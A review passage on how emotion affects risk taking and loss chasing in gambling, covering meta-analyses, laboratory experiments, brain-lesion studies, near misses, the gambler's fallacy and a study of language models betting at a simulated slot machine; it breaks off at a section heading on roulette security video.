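On average, fear has a fairly clear but small effect on risk taking. Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), in *The influence of fear on risk taking*, combined 136 results from 9,544 people, some of them anxious by nature and others frightened by the researchers. More fear went with less risk taking, with an average correlation of 0.22. In the experiments that induced fear, the average was about 0.15, so fear accounted for only about 2% of the differences in risk taking.

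The correlations also ranged from 0.84, where fear went with much less risk taking, to −0.52, where it went with much more. Studies that frightened people more did not find larger effects, which is odd if fear itself was responsible. Among the studies of choices, the average correlation was 0.31 when people could win money or another tangible reward and 0.14 when they couldn't, so studies with hypothetical bets may underestimate the effect.

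If fear generally makes people cautious, it does not easily explain the "near-panicky rush" to bet at Monte Carlo. Panic at a casino may be closer to a fear of missing a win, which differs from the fear people feel after a horror film scene.

*The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022) combined 28 experiments on fear, anger, happiness and other emotions. The effects differed between emotions, even between unpleasant ones, and the pattern partly matched Lerner and Keltner's theory. Unlike Wake and colleagues, this analysis found no sign that financial consequences changed the effect. But it covered few studies, and their results varied, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

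In some experiments, mood had hardly any effect. *Impact of Induced Moods, Sensation Seeking, and Emotional Contagion on Economic Decisions* describes an experiment that induced sad, neutral and joyful moods in the same 88 people on different occasions. Mood did not significantly affect how often they gambled, but their appetite for strong sensations did. The keenest sensation seekers may have chosen differently when sad than in the other moods, though the statistical evidence was borderline.

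Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2024), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, looked more closely at whether the intended emotion causes the change. One group watched a scene from the horror film *The Shining*, and another watched news footage about BSE, a cattle disease that can kill people who eat infected beef. A third group watched a film about the Great Barrier Reef. Everyone then stated how much each of two lotteries for £12 was worth to them. In one lottery they knew the chance of winning was 50%, and in the other they drew a disc from a bag without knowing the mixture of colours.

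The films affected the men's valuations but not the women's. The effect was stronger for the news footage than for the horror film, and stronger for the lottery with unknown odds. Moods might therefore matter more at a slot machine, where players rarely know the odds, than at a roulette table, although Wake and colleagues found no reliable difference between known and unknown odds.

Masters and colleagues also asked people to rate 25 emotions before and after. *The Shining* made people more afraid, but those who reported more fear did not value the lotteries differently from those who reported less. For the news footage, no emotion reliably predicted a person's valuations. The ratings therefore give little support for the idea that fear changed the men's choices, which group averages alone would have suggested. However, people may be poor at rating their own feelings.

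### Comparing people and following one person

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers sort their results. *Chasing emotional losses* (Bennett, Fulton and Forbes, 2024) lists Isen and Patrick's experiment among those in which happiness reduced risk taking. The cheerful students did bet less on the risky bets, but they bet more on the safe ones. Researchers can also group sadness, fear and anger together as "negative emotion", though most of the theories predict that they have different effects.

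Masters and colleagues found a sex difference, and *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) discusses others. It considers whether anger makes men in particular take more risks, and points out that men also tend to react more angrily to aggression and disasters.

Mood's effect on risk-taking might also depend on experience. In three studies of poker, Morgan (2013), in *Playing Against the Odds*, changed players' moods and then recorded how much risk they took. In the first two studies, one with hypothetical hands and one with play in a laboratory, mood influenced less experienced players more. In the third, which added a reward, mood influenced experienced players more during the first 20 minutes, so experience doesn't reliably protect players from the effects of mood.

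In *The effect of emotion regulation on risk-taking and decision-related activity*, people reinterpreted an emotion unrelated to the gambles to make it less upsetting, and then made less risky choices. Several earlier studies had found that controlling emotions led to more risk taking. The new result might be due to a calmer mood, or to the effort of self-control carrying over to the gambles.

Bennett and colleagues suggest that findings also conflict because many studies do not separate differences between people from changes within one person. Mood and risk taking can be related in opposite ways at these two levels. Suppose Anna's mood averages 70 out of 100 and she takes the riskier of two gambles 60% of the time, while Ben's mood averages 40 and he takes the riskier gamble 40% of the time. A researcher who compares them will correctly conclude that happier people take more risks. If Anna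 and Ben both take more risks when they feel worse than usual, a researcher who follows either of them for a month will also correctly conclude that unhappiness increases risk taking.

To separate the two effects, Bennett and colleagues wrote each mood rating as

rating = *μ* + *z* × *σ*,

where *μ* is the person's average rating, *σ* is the standard deviation of that person's ratings, and *z* is how many standard deviations the present rating is above or below the average. If Anna's standard deviation is 10, a rating of 55 gives her a *z* of −1.5. Ben would be unusually happy at 55.

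They applied this to 829 people who chose between pairs of cards. Each card showed two possible results, from a gain of 200 points to a loss of 200, and their probabilities. Every three to five rounds, people moved a slider to show how happy they were, 56 times in all. In both experiments, people chose the riskier card more often when they felt worse than usual, but the effect was very small. For a typical pair of cards, a mood one standard deviation better lowered the chance of choosing the riskier card by about 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

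People who were unhappier on average also took more risks, but this appeared only when Bennett and colleagues fitted a model based on prospect theory. In that model, a bad mood made large gains more attractive, so winning 200 points seemed closer to twice as good as winning 100. The researchers suggest that unhappy people take the chance of a big win to cheer themselves up, as mood maintenance implies.

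The game produced many of the ups and downs in mood, so this was not an experiment on incidental emotion. Bennett and colleagues controlled for the result of the previous round, but not for everything before it. Someone who has lost five rounds out of six may be unhappy and may also want the points back, so mood and risky choices would be correlated even if the mood did not cause the choices.

People who say they act rashly when emotional take slightly more risks in laboratory tasks, according to *Emotion-related impulsivity and risky decision-making*, which combined 51 studies of nearly 15,000 people. The result was consistent across two decades of research, but it is a difference between people and does not show that a particular feeling led to a particular bet.

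### Faster play after a loss

Experiments on integral emotion have the advantage that the feeling and the bet come from the same game. In *Winning and Losing*, Verbruggen, Chambers and colleagues (2016) studied 180 students in five experiments. In each round, a student chose between a sure number of points and a gamble with the same expected value, such as 50 points for certain or a 25% chance of 200. The student then saw the result and pressed a key when ready to continue. At the end, the computer picked ten rounds at random and paid £1 for every 100 points, up to £5.

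These students sped up after losing a gamble, although psychologists usually find that people slow down after a mistake. The table shows the students' average time to start the next task, in milliseconds.

| Next task | After losing a gamble | After winning a gamble | After taking the sure points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another gamble (first experiment) | 485 | 573 | 669 |
| Another gamble, with questions about feelings in half the rounds | 416 | 455 | 483 |
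| Another gamble, with pictures of casinos in the background | 612 | 723 | 772 |
| Judging whether a circle was dark or light | 465 | 575 | 605 |
| Judging a circle, but sometimes having to hold back the answer | 633 | 742 | 751 |

The gambler's fallacy could explain why someone starts the next gamble faster after a loss, since a win might seem due. To test this, Verbruggen and colleagues asked 40 of the students to rate, from 0 to 100, how pleased they were with each result and whether their chances of winning had increased. Pleasure averaged 73 after a win and 16 after a loss, while the increase in their chances averaged 39 after a win and 28 after a loss. The students started faster after losing even though they were less hopeful than after winning, whereas the fallacy would have made them more hopeful. The test covered single results, so the fallacy could still matter after a longer streak.

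The circle tasks are further evidence against it, because students could not win points by judging circles. Verbruggen and colleagues think the cause is frustration, and compare the result with an old experiment in which hungry rats ran faster down a second runway after finding no food at the end of the first. Another possible explanation is that the circles came between one gamble and the next, so students who wanted to gamble again had a reason to get through them quickly.

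Students were fastest after losing a gamble with a low chance of a large prize. The expected value was the same as for a smaller, more likely prize, so they seem to have reacted to the size of the prize they had missed. Frustration would explain this well, but students did not start significantly faster after losses that they said displeased them more.

Losses affected how fast the students chose more than what they chose. They gambled in 51% of rounds after a loss, 48% after taking the sure points and 44% after a win. The rise after losses was small and the evidence for it is weak, while the fall after wins was clearer. More than half of the seven-percentage-point difference between losses and wins came from caution after winning, so comparing only those two could overstate loss chasing.

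Students who sped up more after losing did not tend to gamble more, as would be expected if one burst of frustration caused both changes. Having to rate the last result before choosing also affected students' choices. In those rounds, they gambled less after a loss than after taking the sure points, but they gambled more after a loss if they thought their chances had improved. Pausing to think may therefore help gamblers only if they don't conclude that a win is due.

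### Higher bets on losing streaks

Verbruggen and colleagues looked at one result at a time, but many gamblers say they start chasing after several losses. Studer and colleagues tested this on a simulated roulette wheel with eight red and eight black segments. Only one of their three experiments measured bets. In that experiment, 39 students started with £5 and bet between 10p and 90p on each of 90 spins. In the other two, 80 other students rated their confidence in each prediction.

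Each extra loss in a losing streak raised the odds of an above-average bet by about 32%. At that rate, a student who bet high half the time after one loss would bet high about 70% of the time after four. Winning streaks had no reliable effect on bets. Confidence did not rise during losing streaks, and in general the students were less confident after a loss than after a win.

Studer and colleagues conclude that expecting to win was not why the students raised their bets. They prefer prospect theory's explanation that a player who is already behind minds a further loss less and values a recovery more. This could lead even a calm player to chase losses, and the researchers did not measure the students' feelings.

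The gambler's fallacy may still account for part of the rise, because losing streaks often coincide with streaks of one colour. Students bet more as a colour streak grew, especially when they bet against it. Studer and colleagues analysed colour streaks and losing streaks separately, so some of the high bets on losing streaks could have come from students who were sure the colour had to change. The confidence ratings count against this, but they came from different people playing a slightly different game.

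The wheel had no green pocket, so unlike in a casino, betting more didn't cost players money on average. The same was true of the gambles in *Winning and Losing*.

### People who have trouble identifying their feelings

Bibby (2016), in *Loss-Chasing, Alexithymia, and Impulsivity in a Gambling Task*, found that people with more alexithymia, a personality trait that makes it hard to identify and describe feelings, chased losses more. The reverse might be expected if strong feelings cause loss chasing. Bibby gave 60 students a questionnaire about alexithymia, and 18 scored at or near the level that suggests a clinical problem.

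The students then played 100 rounds of a game in which the computer hid a token in one of ten boxes. Some boxes were red and the rest blue, and players bet points on the colour of the right box. The possible bet climbed slowly from 10% to 90% of their points until they stopped it. Those with high alexithymia bet 22.7% of their points after a win and 27.0% after a loss. The other students bet 22.6% after a win and 23.8% after a loss, a difference that could easily be chance. (Bibby's discussion gives these last two figures the other way round, and 23.9% instead of 23.8%, but the table of results gives this order.)

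In a second experiment, with 49 students, the possible bet started at 90% and fell, which led to much larger bets. This time both groups bet a larger share after losing. The share rose from 61.7% to 67.8% among students with low alexithymia and from 62.4% to 73.4% among those with high alexithymia. Impulsive students did not chase losses more than others, but they may have had no chance to, since everyone had to wait for the bet to fall.

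Bibby argues that people chase partly because they fail to process the emotional effect of a loss. On this account, a bad feeling works as a warning, and people who can't read it keep betting. In the second experiment, difficulty in identifying and describing feelings was associated with a bigger rise in betting after losses, at least when the chances were close to even. A habit of ignoring one's inner life was not. But people with alexithymia, as this difficulty with feelings is called, still have emotions. Someone who feels frustrated without recognising it might also be slow to stop, in which case the emotion would cause the chasing.

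It is also doubtful how much of this was chasing. Bibby measured bets as a share of the player's points, and that share rises after a loss if the player simply bets the same amount again. A player with 1,000 points who bets 240 has 1,240 after a win and 760 after a loss. The typical student with high alexithymia bet 22.7% of their points after a win and 27.0% after a loss, which in this example is 281 points and 205 points. In points, that student therefore bet less after losing. These students may just have been slower to cut their bets as their points ran down.

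The larger bets were not a bad idea either. When nine boxes out of ten were the same colour, a bet on that colour won 90% of the time. Betting as much as possible maximised expected value, and even Kelly's cautious rule gives a bet of 80%. Students with high alexithymia bet 42% in that situation after a loss. Only the three best scores earned a prize, which gave anyone who had fallen behind another good reason to take risks.

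### House money, breaking even and losses on paper

In 1990, Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson found that people who had just won money were often more willing to gamble with it. They called this the house-money effect, after gamblers who say they are playing with the casino's money, and explained it by how people keep accounts in their heads.

Prospect theory could explain this. By Tversky and Kahneman's formula, a $50 loss lowers the value of a player's position by about 26 units if the player is $100 ahead, but by about 70 units if the player is level. The loss hurts less when earlier winnings can absorb it, provided that the player counts the winnings and the new bet together.

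After a loss, Thaler and Johnson's participants were often more cautious, because another loss would hurt more. They were less cautious when a gamble gave them a chance to break even. This break-even effect can make a larger bet more attractive than a smaller one. A player who is $50 down may see little point in betting $10 on red, which would leave them $40 or $60 down, but may be tempted to bet $50.

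Students in *Winning and Losing* gambled less after a win, but this does not necessarily contradict the house-money effect, because they had no growing pile of winnings. The computer paid them for ten random rounds. They also had no total to bring back to zero, which may be why their losses had so little effect on their choices. Studer and colleagues did not show a running total either, yet bets rose during losing streaks, so people may not need to know exactly how far behind they are to raise their bets.

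In 2016 the economist Alex Imas showed that the effect of a loss can depend on whether the player has paid it. Participants kept their money in an envelope and decided, in each of four rounds, how much to stake on a lottery with a large prize that they would probably not win. Before the last round, some of those who had lost handed over the money, while others knew how much they had lost but still had it in the envelope. In the last round, those who had paid took less risk and those who had not yet paid took more.

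Imas called this the realisation effect. He argued that paying a loss closes the mental account. A player with an unpaid loss of $5 still hopes to break even, but after paying, the player starts again from zero and any new loss counts in full.

Christoph Merkle, Jan Müller-Dethard and Martin Weber repeated the experiment in a 2021 paper and extended it to gains. People again took more risk when results stayed on paper, whether they had won or lost. But this happened only with lotteries that offered a small chance of a large prize, so it may apply to a bet on a single roulette number but not to a bet on red.

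The realisation effect is hard to explain by frustration alone. Paying a loss should be at least as upsetting as knowing it is owed, so frustrated players should chase at least as much after paying. But the payment also interrupted the game, which may have given people time to calm down. *Winning and Losing* offers a little evidence on this point. An unrelated task between gambles did not remove the effect of the last result on choices, while questions that made students think about the result reduced gambling after a loss. Paying might also reduce chasing by making the player think about the loss.

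### Language models at a slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six older language models bet on a slot machine. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemma-2-9B, Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Haiku and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. Each game started with $100, and each spin had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, for an average loss of 10% of the stake. With fixed $10 bets, the models went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games. When they could choose bets from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games, depending on the model.

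After a loss, the share of their balance that the models bet rose by an average of 58%. With fixed bets it rose by 10%, only because the balance had shrunk. The models' written reasoning also contained loss-chasing language, which the researchers counted with a keyword search.

None of this shows that the models felt frustration or any other emotion. A model can produce such language because people wrote similar things in its training text. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of behaviour, and make no claim about craving or subjective experience.

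## Gamblers with damage to brain areas that process emotion

A language model may raise its bets without feeling anything, but that is weak evidence about people. Researchers can test whether a gambling habit depends on emotion by checking whether people whose emotional reactions are weaker after brain damage still have the habit.

A brain scan may show that an area becomes more active when a gambler loses, but the activity could be a by-product with no influence on the next bet. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (2023) calls this weakness of imaging the "causality gap". If people with damage to the area active during losses no longer react to them, the reaction probably depended on that area. According to *Methods matter* (2018), a double dissociation is even better evidence. For example, damage to one area might stop people reacting to losses without changing what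 they expect after a streak, while damage to another area does the reverse. A general problem such as tiredness or slow thinking probably couldn't explain both results.

However, researchers cannot choose who has brain damage or how far it spreads. Patients may have differed from other people before the injury, so *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (2018) describes the method as only quasi-experimental. Damage also tends to affect the same groups of areas together. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014) show in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* that this can lead researchers to credit the wrong area with a function.

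Three areas matter most here. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is in the lower middle part of the front of the brain and overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex, which is just above the eyes. The amygdala is a small structure deep in each temporal lobe. The insula is a fold beneath the surface at the side of the brain, and it is active when people sense their heartbeat and other bodily states.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

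In 1994 Antoine Bechara and colleagues at the University of Iowa published a card game for testing patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Players take cards one at a time from any of four decks, and nobody tells them what the decks contain. Every card wins money, but some also carry a loss. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the payoffs card by card, and they add up as follows.

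| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

In the Iowa studies, healthy people gradually moved to the good decks, C and D, but the patients went on choosing the bad decks, A and B. They might have done so because they were unusually keen on rewards, indifferent to punishment, or indifferent to the future. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, a 2025 review, describes how the Iowa group tried to separate these explanations with a reversed game, in which each card carried an immediate loss and any reward came later. The good decks now had the larger losses and the larger rewards, so someone who loved rewards or ignored losses should have done well. The patients still chose the bad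 decks, which suggests they gave too little weight to the future.

The researchers also measured how much the players' skin sweated, a common sign of emotional arousal. The patients reacted after wins and losses. But according to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (2025), they did not develop a reaction before choosing a card, which would have helped them tell bad decks from good ones. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, one of the Iowa group, explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis. It holds that people learn to link a choice with the bodily feelings that followed it in the past, and that these feelings return as a warning or an encouragement when they face the choice again. On this view, a healthy player feels uneasy when reaching for deck B and picks another deck, but a patient takes the card because they don't feel that unease.

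On this account, emotion protects gamblers from bad bets. But when Iowa researchers asked the patients why they kept choosing decks they had just called bad, their most frequent answer sounded like a false belief: "I thought that my luck is going to change". Xue and colleagues report this as an unpublished clinical observation, and the patients may have made up the reason afterwards.

### Whether players feel their way or work it out

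The main dispute is whether healthy players follow their feelings or work out which decks are good. Tiago Maia and James McClelland argued in 2004 that players know much more about the decks than the Iowa group had thought. The Iowa group replied the next year. Chiu, Huang and colleagues examined the results again in 2022 in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*.

Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, recorded players' skin responses and asked what they knew after every ten cards, to test which came first. Most players had some useful knowledge by about the twentieth card. Their skin responses before choosing did not differ between good and bad decks at any stage, although they played well. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) also failed to find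 the predicted skin responses, in a different game whose odds changed during play. According to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, defenders of the hypothesis answer that somatic markers need not be unconscious or replace reasoning. This reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because players' knowledge of the decks no longer counts against it.

Another possible explanation for the patients' choices is that they are slow to change any habit that used to be rewarded, whether or not they lack a warning feeling. Deck B wins $100 on each of its first eight cards and has no loss until the ninth, so a player has to give up a preference that was successful at first.

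Healthy players aren't always good at the game either. *Immediate gain is long-term loss* cites a growing number of studies in which they preferred deck B, which wins nine times out of ten but loses money overall. *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* lists other brain areas where damage can lower scores: the amygdala, the striatum (a deep brain structure involved in learning from rewards) and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (an upper outer part of the frontal lobe important for working memory). A low score is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks emotional signals.

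### Patients who kept investing after losses

If emotion protects people from bad bets, it might also scare them off good ones. Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this with a favourable game in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005). They gave each player $20 in play money. In each of 20 rounds, the player could keep $1 or invest it by handing it to the experimenter, who tossed a coin. Heads paid nothing and tails paid $2.50, so investing returned $1.25 on average. A player who invested every time had about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20. At the end, players got a gift certificate for the amount they had left.

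The researchers compared 15 patients with damage to areas involved in emotion, 19 healthy people, and seven patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Of the 15, eight had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, four to the insula or a neighbouring area that processes bodily sensation, and three to the amygdala. All 15 had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task. The seven patients with dorsolateral damage had done well on it, although poor scores have been reported in other patients with such damage.

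In the table, expected earnings are $20 plus 25 cents for each round in which a player invested. The researchers reported the other figures.

| | Emotion-area patients | Healthy people | Comparison patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested, all rounds | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Invested after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Expected earnings | $24.19 | $22.88 | $23.04 |
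| Actual earnings | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

The 15 patients earned $2.90 more than the healthy people, but their choices account for only about $1.31 of that and luck for the other $1.59. The best strategy, investing in every round, earns $25 on average, which is less than the patients' $25.70. Bad luck reduced the comparison patients' earnings by about $3 each. The investment rates are much better evidence than the earnings because they depend less on the coin tosses.

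All the groups invested often at first, but the healthy people and the comparison patients invested less as the game went on. Shiv and colleagues think the results of earlier rounds upset these two groups and made them cautious. The researchers link this caution to myopic loss aversion, the habit of judging each gamble by itself and refusing it because a loss would hurt. Most people turn down a 50:50 chance to win $200 or lose $150, although they would gain $25 on average.

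The healthy players might have kept their dollar after losing on heads because they expected another heads. The gambler's fallacy doesn't explain their caution, since players who thought tails was due would have invested more after that loss. Shiv and colleagues did not ask players how likely they thought each result was.

Students in the roulette experiment by Studer and colleagues did the opposite and bet more during losing streaks. The way players paid might be one reason for the difference. Players in the coin game handed over a dollar before each toss, though only in play money, and Imas found that people take less risk once they have paid for a loss. Players in the coin game could also sit out a round, whereas the students had to bet on every spin.

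Another 2005 paper, *The dark side of emotion in decision-making* (Shiv, Loewenstein and Bechara), considers whether the healthy players had simply miscalculated. A player who wrongly subtracted the $1 cost from the prize before averaging would think that investing returned 75 cents, less than the dollar they could keep. But we would expect that player to invest rarely from the start, and as often after a loss as after a win. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred emotion from the players' choices and did not measure it directly, as they could have by recording skin responses.

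The 12 patients in this second paper are almost certainly from the first study, because their investment rates match those of the first study's patients when the three with amygdala damage are excluded. The paper is therefore not an independent replication. The 12 patients earned $24.60 on average, which was not significantly more than the healthy people earned. If they are the same patients, the three with amygdala damage must have averaged about $30 and had most of the group's good luck.

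The study also included 32 people in treatment for drug or alcohol dependence, who invested in 80.9% of rounds. Their choices should have earned them about $24.05, but they averaged $27.20. With a fair coin, the chance of a group of 32 averaging that much or more is below one in a thousand, which is another reason to trust the reported earnings less than the choices.

### Why indifference to losses can help or harm

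Earlier coin tosses don't affect later ones, so there was no reason to invest less after a loss. The patients' indifference helped them only because each bet was favourable. If they bet $1 on red in 83.7% of 20 spins at double-zero roulette, they would lose about 88 cents on average, while healthy people betting in 57.6% of the spins would lose about 61 cents. Betting more often raised the patients' expected earnings by $1.31 in the coin game, but it would cost them an extra 27 cents at roulette.

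Ignoring past losses does more harm when they carry useful information, as in the Iowa Gambling Task. A $1,250 loss from deck B is evidence about the deck, and someone who ignores it will keep losing. The same 15 patients who did well in the coin game had done badly with the decks, so they were not generally better at judging bets. Shiv and colleagues expect that people with substance dependence would also keep investing if the coin game became unfavourable, and risk large losses.

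In a later study of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021), people chose between two colours and then bet on their choice. Each colour had either a 30% or a 70% chance of winning, and the chances changed from time to time. Healthy people's bets depended too much on the size of their previous bet. Sixteen patients with damage to one side of the medial prefrontal cortex, the inner part of the frontal lobe, had less of this bias but won no more money, averaging £8.24 against £13.97 for the 33 healthy people.

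MJ, a man with damage on both sides of the brain, won £114, more than anyone else. He did not win significantly more often than the others, but he bet more when his chosen colour was more likely to win. MJ still had emotions, including outbursts of temper at home that could last an hour. He could also take over half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu. So his success is poor evidence that having no feelings makes someone a good gambler.

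Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, had people choose repeatedly between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. Patients with this damage changed their minds more often than other people, but their choices still fitted a consistent order of preference, so the damage doesn't simply make people irrational.

In *Excitatory stimulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reduces cognitive gambling biases*, Kroker, Wyczesany and colleagues (2023) stimulated the area in healthy people with a weak electric current through the forehead. Players could keep a sure amount or gamble for more. Those given sham stimulation gambled more often after a loss than after a win, while those given the real current did not. The researchers describe the sham group's behaviour as the gambler's fallacy. But the screen showed the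 odds of each gamble, and nobody asked whether players thought a win was due, so the players may have wanted to make up for the loss.

Damage and stimulation should have opposite effects on an area, yet both were associated with weaker reactions to the last result. The usual reactions also differed between the studies, since losses made Shiv's healthy players more cautious but Kroker's sham group bolder. Treating this area as the source of gamblers' emotions would therefore be too simple. In *Non‐Invasive Brain Stimulation of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Improves Behavioral Inhibition*, Kroker, Rehbein and colleagues (2026) describe a later experiment on 72 people that also included unfavourable bets. They report that stimulation improved betting, especially when the risk of losing was high.

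### The gambler's fallacy after damage to the insula

In *Damage to Insula Abolishes Cognitive Distortions during Simulated Gambling*, Clark, Studer and colleagues (2014) tested whether patients expect streaks to end, which Shiv's coin game did not. They used a roulette wheel that was half red and half blue, and people named a colour before each of 90 spins. The researchers compared how often people named the colour that had just come up after runs of one or two with how often they did so after runs of three to five. A drop of ten percentage points after the longer runs gives a score of 0.10, so a positive score indicates the gambler's fallacy.

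Healthy people averaged 0.08, and patients with damage in unrelated areas averaged 0.14. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (0.14) or the amygdala (0.16) also showed the fallacy. Patients with insula damage averaged −0.09, so they named the colour of a run slightly more often as the run got longer.

Only six insula patients provided roulette scores. The table gives each patient's roulette score and their score on a slot-machine game that measured the effect of near misses.

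| Patient | Damage reached the striatum? | Roulette score | Near-miss score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | −0.07 | −3.9 |
| 3 | Yes | −0.36 | −4.9 |
| 4 | No | 0.06 | −1.0 |
| 5 | Yes | −0.18 | −9.8 |
| 6 | Yes | None | −1.4 |
| 7 | No | 0.14 | −2.5 |
| 8 | No | −0.12 | 1.4 |

Patient 1 has no usable score for either game. Two of the six leaned towards the gambler's fallacy, and patient 7 did so more than the average healthy person. Without patient 3, the average would be only −0.03. The three patients whose strokes had also damaged the striatum averaged −0.20, while the three without that damage averaged about 0.03. The evidence that the insula itself matters therefore comes largely from three people whose average is a little below the healthy group's. Clark and colleagues say that larger studies are needed to separate the effects of damage to the two areas, but no other group seems to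 have repeated the roulette test on insula patients.

If the effect is real, its cause could be emotional. The insula is involved in sensing bodily states, and Clark and colleagues cite a study in which some smokers with insula damage quit and said they had lost the urge to smoke. But the insula also responds to risk and to surprising results, so damage might affect how a person keeps track of the wheel's past results.

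The insula patients had not lost their feelings in general. They rated their pleasure after a win at over 70 on a scale from −100 to 100, higher than the healthy people did. They also kept at least one mistaken belief about chance, the illusion of control, which is overconfidence that comes from making a choice oneself. In the slot-machine game, they rated their chances of winning at about 54 out of 100 when they picked the symbol and 40 when the computer picked it, although the real chance was one in six either way.

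### Near misses

A near miss is a losing result that looks close to a win, such as a reel that stops one position away from the winning symbol. According to *Gambling and virtual reality* (2024), gamblers find near misses more discouraging than clear losses, yet near misses make them want to keep playing. This could be because they are frustrated or because they believe they are getting better at the game. That belief would be reasonable in darts, where landing close to the target is a sign of skill, but playing a slot machine takes no skill.

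The slot-machine game had two reels. The player or the computer picked a symbol on the left, and the player won a pretend dollar if the right reel stopped at the same symbol. *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (2009), an earlier imaging study of this game, found that near misses activated some of the same brain areas as wins, including the insula. Near misses increased players' desire to continue only when the players had picked the symbol themselves, which fits a belief that skill matters better than it fits simple frustration.

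After each result, Clark and colleagues asked participants to rate how much they wanted to continue, from 0 to 100. Healthy participants' ratings were on average 1.9 points higher after near misses than after clear losses. The difference was 1.4 points in the group with amygdala damage and −3.2 in the group with insula damage. Clark and colleagues say the effect was also present after ventromedial prefrontal damage, but that group's average difference was −0.3. The insula group differed significantly from the amygdala group but not from the ventromedial group. All these differences are small on a 100-point scale, and no real money was at stake.

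Near misses do not affect all casino gamblers in the same way. Sundali, Safford and Croson (2012), in *The impact of near-miss events on betting behavior*, obtained records from electronic roulette terminals in northern Nevada, covering 401 spins and about 36 players on one Saturday night in 2006. They counted a number as a near miss if it was next to the winning number on the wheel or the betting table. When 13 won, for example, the near misses were 1 and 36 on the wheel and 10, 11, 14, 16 and 17 on the table.

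On the next spin, 20 players were less likely to bet on these numbers and ten were more likely to, but the difference was statistically significant for only nine players (five less likely, four more). Overall, the odds of placing a bet that included a near-miss number were about 9% lower. Avoiding those numbers fits the gambler's fallacy, if players think the ball won't land near the same place twice. Players who had more near misses did not play for longer or place more bets.

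That seems to conflict with experiments in which near misses at slot machines prolonged play, but the casino study may not have captured the feeling of nearly winning. Its analysis of the next bet counted 14 as a near miss to 13 even for a player who had no money on 14. The roulette players could also move their chips to other numbers, while a slot player can usually only stop or play again.

### Students who reason well but score badly on the decks

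Xue and colleagues studied emotion in gambling among people without brain damage. They had 438 Chinese university students guess whether a computer would choose a red or a black card, for one yuan a guess. The students knew that the computer chose at random. After one to three cards of the same colour, they mostly guessed that colour again, but after four or more they guessed the other colour 58.4% of the time. Individual students' rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

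Students with higher cognitive ability, measured with tests of intelligence, memory and attention, showed the fallacy more often (a correlation of 0.17). Those with better scores on the Iowa Gambling Task showed it less often (−0.11). Both relationships are weak. Cognitive ability accounts for about 3% of the variation in how often students showed the fallacy, and the Iowa scores account for about 1%.

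Xue and colleagues argue that betting on a reversal takes mental effort, because a person has to track the streak and resist repeating whatever has just won. This fits the finding that people expect fewer reversals under time pressure. They also argue that a healthy emotional system marks losing choices as bad and so weakens the gambler's fallacy.

The correlation with the Iowa scores has another possible explanation. In deck B, only one card in ten carries a loss, so a player who has just lost $1,250 is right to think the next few cards will probably be safe. Students prone to the gambler's fallacy may return to deck B for this reason and score low. Their belief about losses would then explain both results, and their emotions could be normal. Many of the students did poorly on the task anyway. Over the last 60 cards, they took an average of about 35 from the good decks and 25 from the bad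 ones, despite an average IQ of about 124.

If weak emotional signals encouraged the fallacy, patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage should show it especially strongly. Xue and colleagues point out that Shiv's patients kept investing after several losses, but those patients invested just as often after wins, so they don't seem to have thought that tails was due. In Clark's roulette game, the ventromedial group had the same average score as patients with damage in unrelated areas.

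Reacting to a loss and expecting a reversal seem to be separate habits. Patients with ventromedial or amygdala damage hardly reacted to losses in the coin game, yet groups with similar damage still bet on streaks ending. This is some of the better evidence that the gambler's fallacy does not need a strong emotional reaction to losing. Emotion is more likely to explain why the healthy players became less willing to take a favourable bet, though nobody measured their feelings.

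The insula could be an exception, because patients with damage there seemed to lack both habits. In the coin game, the four insula patients invested in 96.8% of rounds after a loss, the highest rate of any group. But Clark's insula patients only named colours and never said how likely each was. They may have believed that both colours were equally likely, as some healthy people do, and lacked only the usual preference for naming the one that had not come up recently.

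## Casino and lottery records of betting after streaks

Laboratory players risk little or nothing when they name the colour that has not come up recently. Casino and lottery records cover people betting their own money, most of whom did not know that researchers would later study their choices. Researchers can use these records to check whether habits seen in the laboratory persist when the stakes are real, but they usually have to guess what the gamblers were thinking.

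### Roulette on security video

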